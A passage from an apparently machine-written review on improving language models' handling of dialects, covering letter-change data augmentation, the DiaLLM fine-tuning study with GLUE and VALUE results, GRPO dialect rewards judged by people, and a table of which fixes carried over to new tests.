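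Unchanged text produced about two-thirds as much gain as text with random letter changes. The letter changes therefore added about 1.5 points on average, but 5.8 points in recognising what German speakers wanted. Text altered to imitate the sounds of dialects did no better than unchanged text.

Scores on standard varieties rose by 0.8 points on average across the five methods, but not on every task. In standard German, the score for picking out details such as times and places fell by about two points with every method.

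The letter changes are random, so they share no dialect rules with the tests, and the gains don't have the problem that Han found. But the tests did not require the model to write answers. Random spelling changes also probably teach the model little about grammar, so there is no reason to expect them to help with features such as double negatives.

### Understanding a dialect and writing it

Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, trained three models on about 20 million word pieces from 18 varieties of English, then fine-tuned them to follow instructions. They tested them on GLUE, a set of language tasks in Standard English, and on VALUE, the same tasks in AAE:

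| Model | GLUE | VALUE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 → 64.0 | 56.1 → 65.6 | 12.3 → −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 → 49.3 | 43.2 → 43.8 | 9.7 → 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 → 50.8 | 52.8 → 43.7 | 10.0 → 7.1 |

The gap between Standard English and AAE shrank for all three models, but only Qwen became much better at AAE. Llama's gap shrank mostly because its Standard English results got worse. Gemma got worse in both varieties, and its gap shrank only because it lost more in Standard English.

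The researchers also trained versions to write in Australian, Indian or Northern British English, using Multi-VALUE to convert the example responses. They then trained some versions further with a reward for dialect features, which a detector counted. Two people per dialect compared responses from versions of Llama 3.1 8B without knowing which version had written each one.

Leaving out ties, the judges found the fine-tuned version more dialectal than an ordinary one in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. Adding the reward through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did not help consistently. The judges preferred the GRPO version over the fine-tuned one in 55% of cases for Indian English, 38% for Northern British English and 46% for Australian English, yet the detector had found the most dialect features in the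 GRPO version. Painter and colleagues acknowledge that the reward and the feature count use the same list, and they treat the count only as a check on training.

The reward stage, GRPO, changed how the models wrote but had little effect on most benchmark scores. For the Northern British version of Llama, the VALUE score went from 45.7% to 45.6%. A model's understanding of dialect questions and its ability to write the dialect therefore need separate tests.

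A language model was an unreliable substitute for the human judges. Microsoft's Phi-4 always found responses from the version with an Australian reward more dialectal than those from a version with a general dialect reward. People agreed in only 34% of cases. (Agreement between the two Australian judges was very low, so the human figure is uncertain too.)

### Which repairs carried over

| Repair | Carried over to | Main test still needed |
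|---|---|---|
| Writing paraphrases before answering | Unclear, because models also attempted more answers | A control that tells the model to attempt every question |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrases | New questions from the same benchmark | Paraphrases by other writers |
| Confidence-adaptive training | New subjects and images, with the same four cues | Other cues and questions that people wrote |
| Training on affixal cues | Other cues and some other benchmarks | General benchmarks, to detect damage |
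| Random letter changes | Real dialects that were not a target of the training | Written answers and differences in grammar |
| Fine-tuning to write a dialect | Human judgements for two of three dialects | More judges, and a check that the answers are correct |

Training with random letter changes passed the most demanding test of transfer, in which the test data came from real dialects and shared no rules with the training data, but it helped only slightly more than ordinary training. Confidence-adaptive training had a much larger effect, raising the answer change rate by 38 points on benchmarks not used in training. However, the same software produced both the training and test questions. Given Han's results, developers need to retest a large gain like this on questions constructed by a different method before they can treat the weakness as repaired.
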